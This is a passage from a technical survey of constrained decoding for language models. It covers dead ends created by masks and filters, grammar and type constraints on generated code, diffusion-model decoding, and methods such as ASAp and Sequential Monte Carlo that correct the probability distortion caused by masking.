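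These constraints eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments. When models had to write whole requests for the synthetic test set, the constraints also raised the average share of correct requests to 28%, roughly three times the rate without them. But among models that could produce any working code, the share of programs that ran (meaning they were complete, had correct syntax and caused no errors) fell from 92% to 81%. Maninger and colleagues suggest that the constraints may have distorted the models' probabilities, an effect that a later section covers.

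### Nested formats

A finite automaton cannot check brackets nested to unlimited depth, because it would have to track an unlimited number of open brackets. The data format JSON and most programming languages therefore need a context-free grammar. The grammar's rules replace a symbol with a sequence of characters and symbols. For example, a list could be either `[]` or a list inside another pair of brackets.

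Some grammars contain symbols that can never turn into finished text. Suppose a designer defines a note as an opening bracket, another note and a closing bracket, but forgets to allow a note with no other note inside it. The rules always permit another opening bracket, so the decoder always has a next token but can never complete a note.

A symbol is *productive* if the rules can turn it into finished text. To find the productive symbols, an algorithm first marks all ordinary characters. It then marks any symbol that has a rule made up entirely of marked items, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the example, the algorithm never marks the note, because the note's only rule contains a note. The designer can then delete every rule that mentions an unproductive symbol.

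A parser that reads from left to right keeps track of the symbols it has recognised so far. This sequence is called a *viable prefix* if it can begin a complete parse. Once all the remaining grammar symbols are productive, the decoder can complete any viable prefix by turning each expected symbol into text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Lookahead-Then-Verify* that most grammar parsers can already check whether a prefix is extendable. An Earley parser, which handles any context-free grammar, checks a prefix of length $\ell$ in time proportional to $\ell^3$ in general, and to $\ell$ for the simpler grammars common in practice.

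### Tokens that cross boundaries

Grammars describe characters and words, but language models generate tokens, which often cross character and word boundaries. A single token might be ".50", which contains the decimal point and both digits after it. In JSON, one token can contain the end of a string, a comma and the start of the next string.

This is easy with a finite automaton. For each state and token, the software can run the token's characters through the automaton in advance and check whether they lead to a state that the backward search has marked.

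Grammars are harder because nesting creates an unlimited number of situations, so no table can list them all. A token can also end in the middle of a word, before the parser can classify the word. A mask that checks only the first part of each token may allow a token that leads to a dead end. Forbidding every token that crosses a word boundary avoids this problem but can force the model to split text in ways that were rare in its training data.

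According to *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, unnatural boundaries of this kind can make a model behave unusually. Some decoders use *token healing*, which removes the last token before the boundary and lets the model choose again among tokens that begin with the same characters. The survey also calls a decoding method *minimally invasive* if every valid output the model can generate remains possible under the constraint, which is what completeness means for a mask.

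The check must also account for which tokens the decoder can use. If every character is also a token, a text that can continue by one character can continue by one token. This no longer holds once a second filter removes some of those single-character tokens.

### Two harmless filters that create a dead end

Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, demonstrate this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They prompted it for a real number that is at least 0 and less than 1. A format mask required "0." followed by digits, each a separate token. A second filter, a top-200 cut, kept only the model's 200 most probable tokens at each step. Developers often use such cuts to exclude very unlikely tokens.

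Neither filter causes a dead end by itself. After "0.7", the format mask permits ten digits and the stop token, and the top-200 cut permits 200 tokens, but no token is on both lists, so the decoder has nothing to choose. The same happens after "0.0", "0.6", "0.8" and "0.9". After "0.1" through "0.5", the stop token is the only option. The model can therefore produce only these five valid outputs, which have a combined probability of about 56.6%. The other 43.4% leads to dead ends.

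Tokenisation probably contributes to the problem. GPT-2 has tokens for many two-digit numbers, so it would usually write the decimals of 0.75 as one token. This makes another digit after a separate "7" less likely than one might expect. Dead ends also occurred when Iturbide and colleagues widened the cut to 310 tokens. But a decoder that always picks the most probable token writes 0.5 every time, so a developer who tested only this setting would never see the problem.

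The one-step repair looks one token ahead and forbids any token that would leave the decoder with no allowed next token. After "0.", it forbids 0, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the probability of a dead end falls to zero. Step 4 of the decoding loop then rescales the probabilities of the other digits, so a probability of 10% becomes about 17.7%. Iturbide and colleagues prove that this repair never removes a valid output, although it changes the probabilities.

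One pass is enough here because every dead end is one token away. If "0.7" could instead continue only with a 3, and nothing could follow "0.73", the first pass would forbid the 3 and leave "0.7" without a continuation. A second pass would have to forbid the 7. The procedure for building a supervisor needed repeated passes for the same reason when it removed Pending first and then Outsourced.

Iturbide and colleagues prove that repeated passes approach a fixed point, a mask that another pass would not change. With that mask, the decoder either never gets stuck or cannot produce anything. But a language model, unlike a finite automaton, can behave differently after every prefix, and the number of prefixes is unlimited. Each pass would also have to run the model after every candidate token. Computing the whole mask in advance is therefore rarely practical.

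Their alternative, *safegen*, learns the mask while it generates text:

1. Start with a mask that forbids nothing extra, and generate text as usual.
2. If no token is available, remove the last token from the text.
3. Record that this token is forbidden after the text that remains, and continue from there.
4. Keep the record for later outputs.

If the decoder writes "0.7" and gets stuck, it goes back to "0.", forbids the 7 there and picks another digit. When every continuation of a prefix is forbidden, that prefix also counts as stuck, so corrections can move back through several tokens. If the empty text has no options left, the procedure reports failure. It examines only the prefixes the model reaches. In the GPT-2 example with the wider cut, the probability of a dead end under the learned mask fell towards zero over repeated runs.

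Like a monitor that holds steps back, backtracking works only as long as nobody has acted on the text. A chatbot that shows each word immediately can't take one back without the user noticing, and a tool call that another program has already carried out may be impossible to undo.

### Running out of tokens

The budget mask in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* keeps a valid ending within the token limit. To do so, it needs the length of the shortest completion from each point.

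For a finite automaton, the decoder can compute the length of the shortest completion from each state in advance. Every accepting state gets distance 0. Every other state gets one more than the smallest distance among the states that a single token can reach, and the calculation repeats until the distances stop changing. This is the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths, and it needs at most as many rounds as there are states. With $r$ tokens left, the mask allows a token only if that token and the shortest completion after it total at most $r$ tokens.

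The calculation has to count tokens rather than characters. In the table above, "12" needs three more characters, but one token is enough if the vocabulary contains ".50". Counting characters would stop the model from writing longer amounts that still fit within a token budget.

*Breaking the Space Barrier* proves that its mask is the least restrictive one that always works. If a mask allowed any further token, some model would pick that token and produce an invalid output.

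Nested formats have no finite list of states, so they need a different calculation. *TruncProof* (2026) handles JSON with an LL(1) parser, which chooses each grammar rule by looking at only the next symbol. The parser keeps a list of the symbols still to come, which lets the decoder quickly find the shortest completion. The decoder masks any token that would break the grammar or exceed the limit. In tests with models including Gemma 2 and Llama 2, TruncProof produced valid JSON under tight limits where existing methods almost always failed.

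A budget mask can still ruin the content. Near the limit, it may force the model to close a string in the middle of a sentence or end a list after two of ten entries. The result is valid but may be useless to the person who asked for it.

### Outputs that never end

A larger budget does not help if the model never moves towards an ending. Besides opening brackets forever, a model can add whitespace forever, because JSON permits any number of spaces and line breaks between elements, so an exact mask always allows one more.

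*Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) tested whether the token limit was the problem by raising it from 512 to 4,096, up to forty times the default used in its experiments. For existing methods, the share of JSON outputs that matched the required structure barely changed. Some methods produced syntactically valid JSON nearly 100% of the time without matching that structure. The paper attributes this to decoders that keep choosing locally valid steps, such as opening nested objects, with nothing to guide them towards a complete output. For some methods, raising the limit mainly made decoding slower.

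Random sampling is guaranteed to end an output eventually only if the chance of ending does not shrink too far. Suppose that, at any point, the model has at least a 10% chance of finishing within the next 50 tokens. The chance that it is still writing after $50n$ tokens is then at most $0.9^n$, or about 0.5% after 2,500 tokens. Repetition can violate this assumption, because a long row of line breaks may make another line break even more likely.

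Filters can also reduce the chance of stopping to zero. Iturbide and colleagues found this when they asked a Qwen3 model for a number in scientific notation. At the recommended settings, the stop token scored so low that it rarely survived the filters. Their repair for dead ends does not address this, because it removes only prefixes that eventually leave the decoder with no tokens, and a model that can write digits forever but never stop always has another token. A backward search from accepting states would catch this case, as long as the automaton includes every filter in use.

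A designer can often fix the format itself by allowing at most one space between elements or by limiting the depth of nesting. *Stay Within Your Bounds* guides the decoder by its distance from an accepting configuration, so that it moves towards completion long before it reaches the token limit. A budget mask also forces the output to end, but it acts only when few tokens remain. By then, the model may have used most of its tokens on blank lines.

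### Models that fill positions out of order

The models discussed so far write text from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks. At each step, it predicts probabilities for all the blanks at once and fills in some of them. It may write the end of a line before the middle, so an ordinary check on the text already written no longer works.

A method by Mündler and colleagues checks whether text with gaps could still become valid. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes each gap can hold any number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues show how this assumption can lead to a dead end. Suppose a model writing C code has produced "for (" followed by two blanks, and proposes a closing bracket for the second. This leaves one blank inside the brackets, where a valid "for" statement needs at least two semicolons. The method accepts the bracket because it assumes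 the blank can hold both. In one of their test cases, decoding stalled with a single blank left where the program still needed a variable name, a closing bracket and a semicolon.

Their own method, LAVE, uses the model's predictions to look ahead. When the model proposes a token, LAVE takes the text up to the last filled position, fills its gaps ten times with samples from the predicted probabilities, and checks each result with an ordinary parser. If at least one result is extendable, LAVE accepts the token, because that result proves that the gaps can hold a suitable filling of exactly the right length. If all ten fail, LAVE rejects the token and the model proposes another.

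LAVE can reject a good token if none of the ten fillings it samples is valid. To estimate how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues took the beginnings of correct C++ programs and blanked out about a fifth of the tokens, so that a valid filling existed. At least one of ten samples was valid in 98.1% of cases for the model Dream-7B and 97.3% for LLaDA-8B. After five rejections in a row, LAVE replaces the text with the last gap-free version that passed the parser. If the text has no gaps, it adds one token from the parser's list of valid next tokens.

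The table gives the percentage of outputs with correct syntax when each model had one attempt per task.

| Model and task | No constraint | Gaps of any length | LAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, JSON | 85.4 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| LLaDA-8B, C++ | 74.2 | 86.1 | 90.9 |
| Dream-7B, JSON | 86.8 | 94.9 | 99.0 |
| Dream-7B, C++ | 76.2 | 87.6 | 96.0 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the extra running time as negligible in most settings. Averaged over the four models they tested, it was about 3% for JSON but about 28% for C++. Better syntax also helped more programs pass their tests. For Dream-7B's C++ programs, the share that passed rose from 25.6% to 33.5%.

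Every remaining invalid output used the full 256 tokens, often because the model repeated spaces or line breaks. LAVE checks that a text can be completed but not that the completion will fit within the limit, so it still needs a way to handle endless outputs.

In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) avoid trial and error. They illustrate the difficulty with a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so either position must allow a decimal point. But if the model fills the two positions independently, it can also write "..". Masking each position separately therefore can't exclude ".." while permitting both valid numbers.

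Their method combines the model's probabilities with a backward search. Let $p_i(v)$ be the predicted probability of token $v$ at position $i$, and let $\delta(s,v)$ be the state that the automaton reaches from state $s$ after reading $v$. For an output of length $L$, define $\beta_L(s)$ as 1 if $s$ is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Then work backwards:

$$\beta_{i-1}(s) = \sum_v p_i(v)\,\beta_i(\delta(s,v)).$$

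The number $\beta_i(s)$ is the probability that independent choices for the remaining positions would complete the text correctly from state $s$. If it is zero, $s$ is a dead end at that position. The decoder then draws tokens from left to right, choosing each token $v$ with probability proportional to $p_i(v)\,\beta_i(\delta(s,v))$.

Suppose the two-character number can contain only "1" and ".", each with probability one half at both positions. Choosing each character independently produces ".." a quarter of the time. The calculation gives ".." a probability of zero and "11", "1." and ".1" a probability of one third each.

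At every step, the model draws a complete valid text, keeps some of its tokens and blanks out the rest. The kept tokens can be completed in exactly the positions available, because the drawn text is one such completion. The calculation starts from the last position, so it accounts for the length limit.

Working through the positions one by one more than doubled the running time in a test on 200 function-calling tasks. Dang and Ermon therefore reorganised the calculation as a tree so that many positions could be handled in parallel, which reduced the extra time to 4%. On a set of function calls based on real user requests, the constraint raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model used the most probable tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random. All the constrained outputs had the required form, so the remaining errors were in their content. On database queries,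 the constraint raised the share of valid outputs from 72.2% to 100%, but accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 53.0%.

Dang and Ermon object that methods like LAVE cannot guarantee a valid output within a fixed number of samples. LAVE's recovery step seems to answer part of this objection, since it can fall back on the parser's list of valid tokens, but it does not solve the length problem. The exact method, however, needs a finite automaton and does not handle context-free grammars directly. Because the output has a fixed length, a finite automaton exists in principle for any format, but it may be far too large to use. Even for a 4×4 Sudoku, Dang and Ermon's automaton enforces only the layout and the given digits, because including the row, column and box rules would have made it exponentially larger.

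## What changes when the constraint concerns meaning as well as form?

A grammar describes the form of a program but can't express most rules about meaning, such as the rule that a function must receive text where it expects text. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) had open models write TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checks, which enforce rules like this one. About 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors, and the other 94% were failed type checks.

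A decoder that enforces such rules can keep the loop described above. At each step it still has to determine whether the text so far has a valid completion, but "valid" now means well typed, equivalent to a given program, or free of a certain kind of error.

### A grammatical prefix with no valid completion

Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, use a tiny language to explain the problem. Each statement declares a variable by giving its type (`int`, `float` or `str`), its name and its value. The value can be a number, quoted text, an earlier variable or a sum, and it must have the declared type. Adding two numbers gives a number, and any sum involving text is invalid.

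The prefix `str foo = "bar" +` has many grammatical continuations, such as `str foo = "bar" + 5`, but none of them is well typed, because the declaration needs a value of type `str` and no sum has that type. The decoder therefore has to forbid the plus sign, even though the grammar allows it. Without the plus sign, `str foo = "bar"` is a complete and valid statement.

An ordinary type checker doesn't help here because it checks finished programs. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `1 + myString`, which would probably count as an error as a finished expression but can still be extended to `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers. A decoder that ran an ordinary checker after every token would block the longer expression.

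### Why no checker can get every case right

For some properties, no algorithm can always tell whether a prefix is extendable. Suppose a language runs its statements in order, and a program is valid if it never divides by zero. If `x = 1/0` is added after any program $P$ that contains no division, later text cannot remove it, so the resulting prefix is extendable exactly when $P$ runs forever and the division is never reached. A checker that was always right would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

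Whether a prefix can be completed can be undecidable even when finished outputs are easy to check. Suppose a valid text consists of a program followed by a full record of its run, from first step to last. Anyone can check a finished text by replaying the steps. But the program alone can be extended to a valid text only if it eventually stops, which is undecidable in general. Nagy and colleagues note that constraints on programs in general have this gap between checking finished outputs and checking prefixes.

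For such a property, a checker can't be sound, complete and always terminating. One that always terminates must either accept some dead ends, which makes it unsound, or reject at least one extendable prefix, which makes it incomplete. When it rejects an extendable prefix, the decoder loses every valid output that begins with that prefix. Giving up termination hardly helps, since a decoder can't wait forever. A designer who sets a time limit must decide whether to accept or reject a prefix when the checker runs out of time, and so still has to choose between the same two errors.

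The argument doesn't cover properties for which the question is decidable, which include many useful ones. In the tiny language, a checker only has to work out which of three types an unfinished expression can still have. A limit on length also makes the question decidable whenever finished outputs can be checked, because only finitely many completions remain. This has little practical value by itself, because with 50 tokens left and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{250}$ texts to try. Practical checkers take shortcuts, which can exclude valid programs that no theorem requires them to exclude.

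### Searching for a type that fits

Mündler and colleagues illustrate their method with a program in which `num` is a number and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects text. Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. Type-constrained decoding handles the case as follows:

1. Parse the program so far and record the type of every declared name.
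2. Find the type that the current position requires (text) and the types that the unfinished expression could already have (number).
3. Search a graph in which the nodes are types and the edges are operations. From a number, `.toString` leads to a function that returns text, and calling that function gives text.
4. Accept the model's proposed token if the search reaches the required type. Otherwise reject it and sample another.

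CodeLlama then wrote `.toString()`, and the program compiled.

The graph can be infinite, because functions can return functions without end. The search therefore skips most types that are more complex than both its start and its goal. It always terminates, and every path it finds corresponds to a real completion, so the checker is sound. The checker is incomplete because the search can miss a path through a complicated type. The implementation also leaves out parts of TypeScript, such as user-defined types and calls to functions defined later in the program.

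On two sets of short programming tasks, the method cut compilation errors by an average of 75% and 52%. Perfect syntax checking would have cut them by 9% and 5%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms. For Gemma 2 2B on the HumanEval tasks, it rose from 29.1% to 30.2%. The relative gain was 37% when models had to repair programs that didn't compile. Median generation time increased by 39% on one set and 52% on the other. When the whole vocabulary was checked at each step, as a mask requires, every task took more than five minutes. Checking only the proposed token is much faster, since with Gemma 2 2B the first proposal passed 99.4% of the time.

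Some compilation errors remained because the model never finished writing the program. In one case, the checker steered CodeLlama away from `.sort`, which numbers don't have, so the model wrote `.toString()` instead and then kept adding conversions.

In their evaluation, Mündler and colleagues imitated a tool that covers all of TypeScript by keeping every unconstrained program that compiled and applying the constraint only where compilation had failed. The constraint therefore could not break a program that already worked.

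### Checking whether any valid program is left

Nagy and colleagues separate the rule from the parsing. Let $\mathrm{PrefixSpace}(u)$ be the set of syntax trees of all completions of the prefix $u$, and let $\varphi$ be the rule. Then $u$ is extendable exactly when

$$\exists t \in \mathrm{PrefixSpace}(u):\ \varphi(t).$$

Researchers who generate programs from specifications call this *realizability*: whether a given set contains a program that meets a requirement.

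Suppose the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has written `1+2`. ChopChop goes through four steps:

1. List the ways to read the last characters. The 2 may be a finished number or the first digit of a longer one.
2. Describe the set of all possible syntax trees. The set is infinite, but a finite description can refer back to itself, as in "a number, or a member of this set plus a number".
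3. Apply a *pruner* for each rule. One removes trees that contain even numbers, and another removes trees with an odd total.
4. Check whether any tree remains.

The prefix `1+2` itself breaks the rule, but it can still be extended to `1+21`, which is valid. If the model proposes another plus sign, the 2 becomes a finished even number and no valid completion is left, so the decoder rejects the token.

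A pruner may approximate, and its author chooses whether it errs by accepting too much or rejecting too much. Nagy and colleagues studied a task in which models had to rewrite a program as an equivalent one. Because program equivalence is undecidable in general, they counted two programs as equivalent only if a fixed list of rewriting rules, such as swapping the two sides of an addition, connects them. The checker is sound and complete for this narrower property, but it rejects programs that are equivalent for some other reason. Among 600 outputs from decoders without the equivalence check, Nagy and colleagues found eight equivalent programs that the list had missed. With the check, CodeLlama-13B produced an equivalent program in 38 of 50 attempts, compared with 15 when only the grammar constrained it and 13 without any constraint. These figures come from the version of the test that told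 models to mark off their code.

For types, Nagy and colleagues made the opposite choice from Mündler and colleagues. Their pruner keeps every well-typed program in the part of TypeScript it covers, but it can also keep some ill-typed ones, so the decoder may enter a dead end and have to backtrack. A check on the finished program prevents the decoder from returning an ill-typed one.

The next table shows how many of 360 attempts (72 tasks at five sampling temperatures) produced a program that compiled.

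| Model | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop | Type search of Mündler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 214 | 126 | 274 | 337 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 308 | 289 | 339 | 351 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 259 | 236 | 319 | 347 |

The grammar alone did worse than no constraint because it covered only a fragment of TypeScript and blocked programs outside that fragment that would have compiled. The incomplete type search beat ChopChop's complete pruner because the type search supports more of the language. ChopChop's completeness holds only within its fragment, so a proof of completeness is weak evidence about how many valid programs a constraint will block.

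On these tasks, checking added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token for CodeLlama-13B, which needs about 81 milliseconds to produce a token. This more than doubled the running time, although Nagy and colleagues describe the overhead as very small.

Even with a perfect type check, a model can begin a program that can still be completed as a valid program, but probably not as a useful one. In one program, CodeLlama-7B declared a variable constant and then wrote a loop that had to decrease its value. The type rules forbid the decrease but not the lines leading up to it. At that point, a model tends to fill the remaining space with comments, blank lines or pointless arithmetic.

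### Handing the question to a solver

Some errors depend on the values a program computes. Maghera and colleagues give an example in C:

`int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;`

The call to `malloc` may fail to allocate memory, leaving `x` null, and the division fails if `num` is zero. No later code can repair either fault. Maghera and colleagues argue that ChopChop's self-referring sets are poorly suited to such properties because they would need a separate symbol for every possible value.

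AGDecode uses *attribute grammars*, which attach information to each node of a syntax tree, such as its type or the variables declared so far, and relate neighbouring nodes through equations. It puts a hole wherever text is still missing, turns the equations into logical constraints, and passes them to a solver, which searches for values that satisfy them all. For `str foo = "bar" +`, the constraints require a sum of type `str`, which the equations for sums rule out. The solver finds no way to fill in the missing text, so the decoder rejects the plus sign.

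With an ideal solver, the method is sound and complete. Real solvers sometimes time out or return "unknown", so AGDecode has two modes for handling these cases. In conservative mode, it treats "unknown" as a no, which keeps the method sound but loses some valid programs. In speculative mode, it treats "unknown" as a yes and checks again once the text has grown, so it may discover a dead end late. Maghera and colleagues describe the overhead as modest when checks run at regular program boundaries.

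The same term can mean different things in these papers. One of the theorems that Maghera and colleagues label "soundness" proves that the decoder rejects a prefix only if no valid completion exists. This report calls that property completeness.

### What the lost programs cost

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied Mündler and colleagues' checker to every task, including those the model would have solved without it, and got the opposite result. Unconstrained decoding produced more programs that passed their tests in all 24 combinations of model, task set and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22 of them. At the lowest temperature on HumanEval, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

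A program for counting palindromes shows how this happens. The model began to call a function named `isPalindrome`, to be defined further down, which TypeScript permits. The checker doesn't support such forward references, so it blocked the name after "is", and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled and gave wrong answers. In other cases the same substitution sent the model into an endless loop. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints.

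Undecidability does not force this loss. A compiler handles forward references easily because it can read the whole file. A decoder would have to accept the unknown name and make sure that a definition follows, or be ready to backtrack a long way.

To isolate the effect, Biagiola and colleagues removed single features from a complete grammar for TOML, a configuration file format. The table gives the percentage of outputs that matched the reference exactly.

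| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space allowed before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model most and harmed none. Forbidding one optional space badly hurt the largest model, which ran out of time in 86.5% of its attempts, but hardly affected Qwen2.5-32B. Every configuration can be written without that space, so the restriction removed no content. Forbidding comments harmed none of the models. The harm therefore depends less on how many valid outputs a checker excludes than on whether the model would otherwise have written one of them.

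Biagiola and colleagues also trained models to stay within the checker's limits by rewarding each program that passed. With the constraint, Qwen2.5-32B's HumanEval score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the constraint. The gap closed for Gemma 2 2B, but mainly because its unconstrained programs got worse.

Cesario (2026), in *Language Models Need Some Space*, a student research competition entry at the programming-languages conference PLDI, also argues that decoders should exclude invalid programs entirely, but that overly strict checks can damage a model's ability to follow instructions and write correct code. Cesario proposes reducing variability by preprocessing the training data, designing languages differently or changing the model's architecture. For example, if every program in the training data followed one spacing convention, a checker that enforced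 it would rarely reject the model's output. Cesario also co-wrote the larger study, so the two aren't independent evidence.

### Admitting invalid programs or rejecting valid ones

Biagiola and colleagues favour soundness despite their own results. A sound checker guarantees that every finished program meets the constraint, and developers can later reduce the harm it does by covering more of the language or training the model. The case for soundness is strongest when an output takes effect at once, such as a command that runs as soon as the model writes it.

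The case for completeness is that a decoder that tests each finished program never returns an invalid one, even if its prefix checker admits dead ends, as Nagy and colleagues point out. They also prove that with a complete checker and the usual ways of sampling from the most probable tokens, every valid program the model could produce without constraints is at least as probable with them. However, the decoder spends time on dead ends and sometimes produces no output.

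When compiling takes little time and compute, the procedure Mündler and colleagues used for their evaluation also looks sensible for running such a system. The model writes freely at first, and its output is constrained only on a second attempt, if the first program doesn't compile. An incomplete checker then can't block a program that would have compiled the first time. This approach requires a way to check the finished program. For a property such as "never divides by zero", no final check is always right either, so a system that must never release a faulty program will have to reject some good ones.

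## Are the permitted outputs still likely to be produced?

A mask without dead ends keeps every valid text reachable, but it doesn't determine how often the decoder produces each one. A reachable output that appears once in a million runs is of almost no use to someone who asks once.

Suppose a model begins its text with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Without a mask, only 1% of the texts beginning with A would be valid, while all of those beginning with B would be. Both letters can lead to a valid text, so an exact mask allows both, and the decoder still begins with A 90% of the time.

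Suppose instead that the model writes freely and we discard the invalid texts. Valid texts beginning with A make up $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ of everything it writes, and valid texts beginning with B make up $0.1$. So $0.009/0.109$, or about 8%, of the valid texts begin with A.

The gap can be far wider. If B has a probability of one in a million and only one in a billion of A's continuations is valid, then 99.9% of the valid texts the model would write without the mask begin with B. But the masked decoder begins with B only once in a million runs. A decoder that always picks the most probable token never writes B, although the mask permits it.

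### How masking changes the odds

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model writes the text $x$ without a mask, and let $Z$ be the total probability of all texts in $W$, the set of valid texts. In the first example, $Z$ is 0.109. The target distribution is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/Z & \text{if } x \in W,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Conditioning the model's distribution on validity excludes invalid texts and keeps the relative odds of the valid ones. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) named the task of sampling from the resulting distribution.

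To sample from $g$ one token at a time, a decoder needs $h(u)$, the probability that the model, continuing freely from the prefix $u$, ends with a valid text. Alpay and Senturk show that the correct probability of the next token $t$ is

$$p(t \mid u)\,\frac{h(ut)}{h(u)}.$$

For A, this gives $0.9 \times 0.01/0.109$, the 8% from before. An ordinary mask checks only whether $h(ut)$ is above zero and treats every positive value as 1.

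The errors multiply over a whole text. If the mask leaves a share $m_i$ of the probability at step $i$, the masked decoder writes a valid text $x$ with probability $p(x)/(m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n)$. A text's probability therefore rises most at the steps where the mask removes the most probability. *AdapTrack* (2025) uses this relation to compare the odds of two valid texts. If A's invalid continuations all fail at the next token, the mask leaves 1% of the probability there, and every valid text beginning with A becomes a hundred times too probable relative to the texts beginning with B.

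The same formula limits how far masking can lower a valid text's probability below the correct value, $g(x)$. No $m_i$ exceeds 1, so the text keeps at least its original probability $p(x)$, which equals $Z\,g(x)$. Masking can therefore reduce the probability to as little as half its correct value if half of the model's unconstrained outputs are valid, and to as little as a millionth if one in a million is valid.

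Park and colleagues observed the effect with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it wrote correctly about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit string that begins with 1. With masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, after which the grammar allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates that a model that assigns equal probability to all strings should write 00000 once in 17 outputs under this grammar, but masking raises this to one in two.

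Computing $h$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid completions, and a language model's probabilities depend on every earlier token. Dang and Ermon's backward calculation finds a quantity of this kind, but it relies on a diffusion model predicting each position independently. For ordinary models, *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) proves that no general shortcut exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. In the proof, a model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the constraint accepts only correct solutions. A token-by-token model that matched $g$ would give a puzzle a nonzero probability only if the puzzle had a solution, so that probability would show whether the puzzle was solvable.

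Rejection sampling generates texts without constraints and discards the invalid ones, and it does sample from $g$ exactly. It needs $1/Z$ attempts on average, about nine in the first example. The repairs below are meant to get close to $g$ with fewer attempts.

### Learning from earlier outputs

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), replaces $h$ with an estimate that improves with each output:

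1. Start with an estimate of 1 for every extendable prefix, which is ordinary masking.
2. Generate a text and record the model's probabilities along the way.
3. Work backwards through the text. Set the estimate for each forbidden token to zero, and set the estimate for each prefix to the average over its next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Use the new estimates for the next text.

In the A and B example, suppose again that A's invalid continuations all fail at the next token. The first text probably begins with A. The estimate for A then drops from 1 to 0.01, so the second text begins with A only 8% of the time. One output is enough to correct the estimate here because all the failures are in one place. When they are spread over many branches, the decoder has to visit each branch first.

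The estimates never fall below the true values, and Park and colleagues prove that they converge to those values as the number of outputs grows, if the model rarely writes extremely long texts. Convergence can be very slow. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but becomes about as slow as rejection sampling when there are many, because the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length.

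Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs per task from Mistral-7B. When the task was to write a small program that combines names, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and ordinary masking 12 times. When it was to write a program that extracts a person's initials, ASAp succeeded 69 times and masking 363 times. ASAp was still far from $g$ on this second task, and masking happened to favour the model's most likely answer. On some tasks the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 outputs. Overall the two methods solved nearly the same set of problems, so ASAp offers little to a user who wants one correct program.

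### Writing several drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the odds within a single request. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied this statistical method to language models, at a cost they compare to beam search, a common technique that also keeps several candidate texts. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed it further. Their decoder writes a number of drafts side by side, each with a weight that starts at 1:

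1. Extend every draft by one token, using a mask.
2. Multiply each draft's weight by the share of probability the mask left at that step.
3. When the weights have become very uneven, draw a new set of drafts from the old one in proportion to weight, so that heavy drafts multiply and light ones disappear.

With ten drafts, about nine begin with A and one with B. At the next token, the mask keeps 1% of the probability after A and all of it after B, so the nine A drafts have a combined weight of 0.09 and the B draft has a weight of 1. Each new draft then copies an A draft with probability $0.09/1.09$, which is again 8%. But there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that none of the ten drafts begins with B, and reweighting then cannot produce a text that does.

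The method converges to the target as the number of drafts grows. For plain reweighting, Loula and colleagues note that the number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the distance between the masked distribution and the target. Correction therefore needs the most drafts when masking distorts the distribution most.

The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible next token, such as executing a half-written program on a test case. Loula and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to translate questions into database queries, with ten drafts. Accuracy was 53.1% without constraints, 55.9% with a grammar mask, and 59.7% with both the mask and reweighting. It reached 62.0% when the decoder also redrew drafts and checked that each column belonged to the table in the query. The extra checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token.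 Across their four kinds of task, reweighting never reduced accuracy significantly, but it contributed less than the extra checks.

### Training a model to pass the filter

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, first trains a second model $a'$ to imitate $g$, which reduces the number of rejected attempts. It then samples from $a'$ until a text passes the constraint, so every output is valid. Training alone could not guarantee this, because standard fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero.

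If $g'$ is the distribution of the accepted texts and $r$ the share of attempts that pass, then

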